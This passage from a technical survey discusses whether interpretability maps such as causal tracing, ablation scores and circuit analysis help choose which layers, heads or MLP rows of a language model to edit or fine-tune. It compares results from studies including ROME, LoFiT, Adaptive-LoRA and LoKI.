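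Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at every layer. Averaged over facts, it generalised best in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found the largest effects, so tracing seemed to have predicted where to edit.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

The average layer found by tracing can match the best layer to edit even when tracing doesn't help locate where to edit any particular fact. Suppose tracing puts one fact at layer 4 and another at layer 14, but both are easiest to edit at layer 9. The average traced layer is also 9, but editing each fact at its own traced layer would mean using the wrong layer both times.

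Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two measurements separately for each of 652 facts in GPT-J. They edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. With p for the probability of the new, false answer, they scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there.

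They then tried to predict the rewrite score with regressions. R² is the share of the variation in the score that a regression explains.

| Information used for the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 0.016 |
| Which layer was edited | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

ROME's rewrite score averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. A large part of the 0.947 therefore probably reflects ROME's failure at that one layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, when they used GPT-2, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead.

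They also tried editing goals that were closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject. They tested these goals with four editing methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five. Here the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for the tracing results to explain, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points.

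They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a large enough write from layer 6 can outweigh what layers 16 to 20 add. On this view, tracing correctly shows where a model carries a fact, but many other layers could carry it equally well.

Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing identifies the subject's last token as the position that matters. Their experiments cover only short factual prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters, so localisation could still help when teaching a model a broader skill.

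Some later work edits models without doing its own causal tracing first. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit. This is reasonable if one layer works for nearly every fact.

### How frozen MLPs transmit a change made in attention

Fine-tuning gives another reason to distinguish the parts that carry a change from the parts that training should update. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, only attention had adapters, yet the frozen MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect. The MLPs had learned nothing and were responding to a different input, so their large share is not in itself a reason to move the adapters there.

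For example, suppose attention writes 1 to some entry of the stream, and the MLP above it writes five times any excess over 1, which is zero at first. An adapter raises attention's write to 1.2, so the frozen MLP writes 1 and the total rises from 1 to 2.2. Restoring the MLP's old output removes 1.0 of the 1.2 increase. Restoring attention's old output removes all of it, because the MLP then goes back to writing nothing. The MLP's share of the summed effects is 1.0 / 2.2, or 45%, although the entire change began in attention. Both effects include the MLP's 1.0, so the shares don't divide the credit between independent parts.

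Another problem with the 58.4% figure is that it includes work each block already did before fine-tuning. With no adapter, the MLPs' share was between 56.2% and 60.0% on three datasets, so the figure mostly reflects how much the model depends on its MLPs in general.

A second experiment, which isolates the adapters' effect better, replaced one block's output in the adapted model with that block's output when the adapters were off. The MLPs' share was 62.4% to 63.8% on the same datasets, so the frozen MLPs do transmit much of the change.

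This is compatible with TuCo's split, which would give a frozen MLP no fine-tuning part. The split shows where training changed the computation. Output replacement also includes the effect of a changed input, so it shows how the change reached the prediction.

### Choosing layers by ablating the frozen model

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* also presents some of the more direct evidence that a map can help. Its method, Adaptive-LoRA, scores every layer before training begins. It zeroes the layer's attention output and MLP output separately on a small set of task inputs, and records how much the probability p of the model's top prediction changes:

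score(l) = average of |p − p without attention l| + |p − p without MLP l|

It then trains adapters only in the highest-scoring layers. With adapters in 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers, average accuracy was 59.1% on eight commonsense tests and 43.3% on three mathematics tests, compared with 56.9% and 41.1% for adapters of the same rank in every layer.

These results come from one random seed. The commonsense gain was 1.2 to 1.9 points in three other models with up to about 3 billion parameters, but only about 0.2 points, averaged over three runs, in models with 8 and 32 billion.

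Training fewer layers might help regardless of which ones are chosen, so outperforming a model with adapters in every layer also doesn't show that using the map led to a good choice of layers. A better test compares different ways of choosing the same number of layers. The table does this for a 36-layer model trained on Chinese instructions, using perplexity (lower is better).

| Layers adapted | Nearest the input | Nearest the output | Random | Highest scores |
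|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.1 | 24.9 | 24.6 | 21.1 |
| 8 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| 12 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 16.4 | 12.3 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| 28 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 36 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Choosing layers to adapt by their scores beat choosing them at random for nearly every number of layers, most clearly at 12. But adapting the layers nearest the input did almost as well with 4 or 8 layers and better with 28, and adapting all 36 gave by far the best perplexity. The scores may work partly because they favour early layers. Zeroing an early layer disturbs every layer above it, so it can score highly even if training it would help little.

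The best layers also seem to depend on the task. In a 24-layer model, the sets of seven most important layers for four datasets overlapped by an average of 39.5% per pair, measured as layers in both sets divided by layers in either. Random sets would overlap by about 17%. But sets from repeated calibration samples of one source overlapped by only 65% in the same model, so some of the difference between tasks is noise.

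Calibrating on the wrong task did not lower accuracy much either. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on English instructions, accuracy was 75.2% with layers chosen using those instructions, 73.5% with layers chosen using code, and 70.2% with random layers. If the random baseline used the same training data, choosing layers using code kept about two-thirds of the gain over random layers.

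### Choosing attention heads

A map of attention heads allows a finer choice. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, select a small set of heads and train one vector for each. They find the heads with a short training run instead of tracing. With z for a head's output before the output projection, the selection step learns a scaling vector A for every head:

z ← (1 + A) ⊙ z

A penalty keeps most of the scaling small, and the heads with the largest A are selected. The method then discards the scaling and learns an offset v for each selected head:

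z ← z + v

The offset is the same for every token, so the head always writes an extra W_O^h v to the residual stream. The offset doesn't change where that head attends. Choosing a head therefore means choosing a layer and a small set of directions in which the offset can shift the stream.

The table compares ways of choosing 3% of the heads or, in the last row, one layer. Each score is an average over three models and three tasks: TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions), CLUTRR (reasoning about family relationships) and MQuAKE (reasoning from changed facts).

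| How the heads were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size of learned scaling (LoFiT) | 73.4 |
| Accuracy of a probe on each head | 71.9 |
| Size of offsets learned for all heads | 69.9 |
| Random | 69.4 |
| All heads in the layer with the best probe | 67.2 |

Unlike many of the studies above, this one varies the location and keeps the training method fixed. The four-point gain over random heads is good evidence that location can matter. But the best map came from a small amount of trial training, so it measured how useful it was to change each head, not just how much information the head carried.

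The choice of heads was task-specific for TruthfulQA and MQuAKE. In Llama 2 13B, TruthfulQA accuracy was 56.7% with the heads selected for that task, 54.3% with random heads, and 49.0% with the heads selected for MQuAKE. For CLUTRR, random heads did about as well as selected ones.

With 10% of the heads, LoFiT roughly matched LoRA on these three tasks while training hundreds of times fewer parameters. On commonsense, question-answering and arithmetic tasks it did slightly worse, averaging 60.7% to LoRA's 62.0% in Llama 2 7B. Yin and colleagues suggest that such tasks need more trainable parameters, and that this matters more than choosing good heads.

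*Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) began by examining 167 wrong answers from Gemma 2 9B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts. In 74% of them, the model had recalled an irrelevant or incorrect fact about the subject, though the right fact was usually among its top five candidates. Activation patching and the logit lens pointed to a group of attention heads that retrieve candidate facts and an MLP that helps rank them.

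They then fine-tuned only 32 heads and one MLP on StrategyQA. The other columns show results on commonsense reasoning tests not used in training.

| Model | Parts trained | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 70.7 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 61.2 |
| | All | 79.0 | 74.3 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| | Selected | 80.3 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 62.5 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
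| | All | 77.3 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 52.7 |
| | Selected | 78.5 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 61.1 |

Selective training learned slightly more than full fine-tuning and damaged the other abilities much less. But some or all of this advantage may come from training only about 3% of the model, rather than from choosing these heads and this MLP. Training 32 random heads and a different MLP would show how much the diagnosis contributed.

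### Training the parts that matter least

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) uses a map in the opposite way, to find the parts of the model that contribute least to what it already knows. It trains those parts and freezes the rest.

LoKI's units are rows of the MLP down projection, whereas the values in the key-value account are columns. Each row determines what the MLP writes to one entry of the residual stream. LoKI uses MMLU questions to estimate how strongly each row's contribution affects the answer's logit. It then selects the same number of rows from each layer, choosing those that most often score lowest in that layer.

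Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to call software functions, using 30% of the rows. It scored 58.9% on a function-calling benchmark, about the same as the 58.3% for a LoRA model released by the dataset's creators. Its scores on six general benchmarks fell by an average of 1.2% relative to the original model, compared with 16.1% for the LoRA model. The training settings differed, so the selection rule may not account for the whole gap.

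LoKI trains only down projections, the matrices that Zhu, Gong and colleagues linked to forgetting. Its results suggest that training a down projection does not have to be harmful if the update can change only some entries of the stream.

An ablation study with a smaller Qwen model tested the selection rule. All three versions trained 10% of the rows.

| Rows trained | Average loss on general benchmarks |
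|---|---|
| Lowest scores, same number in each layer | 8.9% |
| Lowest scores in the whole model | 30.5% |
| Highest scores in the whole model | 39.0% |

Low-scoring rows were safer to train than high-scoring ones, but spreading the rows evenly across layers made a bigger difference. Wang, Ping and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues' point about overriding to argue for this even spread, but they did not test random rows spread evenly across the layers, which could preserve the model almost as well.

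The model also uses the low-scoring rows. Zeroing the lowest-scoring 1% of rows in the Llama model cut its benchmark scores by 11.4% on average, compared with 36.7% for the highest-scoring 1%.

Adaptive-LoRA trains the parts with the highest scores and LoKI trains those with the lowest, but the scores answer different questions. Adaptive-LoRA measures what matters for the new task, because its aim is to learn that task. LoKI measures what matters for general knowledge, because its aim is to preserve it. Suppose we could know what training each of three parts would do:

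| Part | Improvement on the new task | Damage to other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

If only the new task matters, part A is best. If the model must not lose anything, only part C is acceptable. If learning the new task and keeping existing abilities count equally, part B is best, with a net gain of 5. Finding B requires maps of both the new task and existing abilities, because we would choose A using only the first map and C using only the second. Real maps are less direct than this table because they measure what a part does now, not what training it would achieve.

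### Whether fine-tuning reuses existing circuits

Maps made before training are more likely to be useful if fine-tuning mostly improves the mechanisms a model already has. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that it does. The paper tested Llama 7B by describing the contents of seven boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in box F", and asking what a given box contained.

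The study used path patching, a form of activation patching that traces effects between particular attention heads, to find a circuit of 72 heads. To test the circuit, it replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and left the MLPs in place. It then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
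| Llama 7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit recovered 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less, so the circuit survived fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the fine-tuned circuit into the original model, that model's performance improved. After fine-tuning, the heads seemed to do the same job with better information about where the right object was.

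However, these percentages include what Llama could already do. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points in the full model but by only 6 or 7 points, less than half as much, with the original circuit alone. A new search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The original search found where the skill was before training, but it missed many of the heads that helped the model improve. The test also kept all the MLPs, so the changes could have begun there.

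### Moving a memorised fact to another layer

Fine-tuning sometimes stores a fact that the model's existing mechanisms fail to use. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught models unfamiliar biomedical and academic facts. A model might learn that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It would then have to name the drug that targets genes expressed in embryos. The models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts but mostly failed to combine them.

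To find out why, Dai and colleagues used self-patching. They ran the model on a question it got wrong and saved the residual stream at the first entity ("embryo") in one layer. Then they reran the question and inserted the saved vectors at a different layer. The table gives accuracy on the biomedical questions that chain two facts.

| Model | Single facts | Chained, no patch | Chained, best patch |
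|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

The last column is an upper limit because Dai and colleagues used the correct answers to identify the most effective layers. A 36-layer model has 1,296 combinations of source and target layer, so a few could succeed by chance, although they report that the gains were well above those from generic perturbations.

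They propose that fine-tuning often stores a fact in layers where the model can recall it directly, but not where the middle layers can use it for a further step. They followed two facts through training, and in both cases patches started to work as soon as the model had memorised the fact. For one fact, the useful information then spread to more layers until the model could answer without a patch, but for the other it stopped spreading before the model could do so. Once a model recalls a fact perfectly, the training error is almost zero, and so are the gradients that could have moved the information further.

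The patches may also work because moving a vector from a late layer to an earlier one sends it through the layers in between a second time. This extra computation could account for some of the improvement even if the fact was already in a usable place.

Based on their diagnosis, Dai and colleagues added a fine-tuning objective that pulls the entity's representation in a middle layer towards its representation in a deeper one. This improved chained answers in all four models and nearly doubled accuracy in Qwen2.5, without harming recall of the individual facts. They used the diagnosis to set a target for the middle layer's activations, and left the choice of which weights to change to gradient descent.
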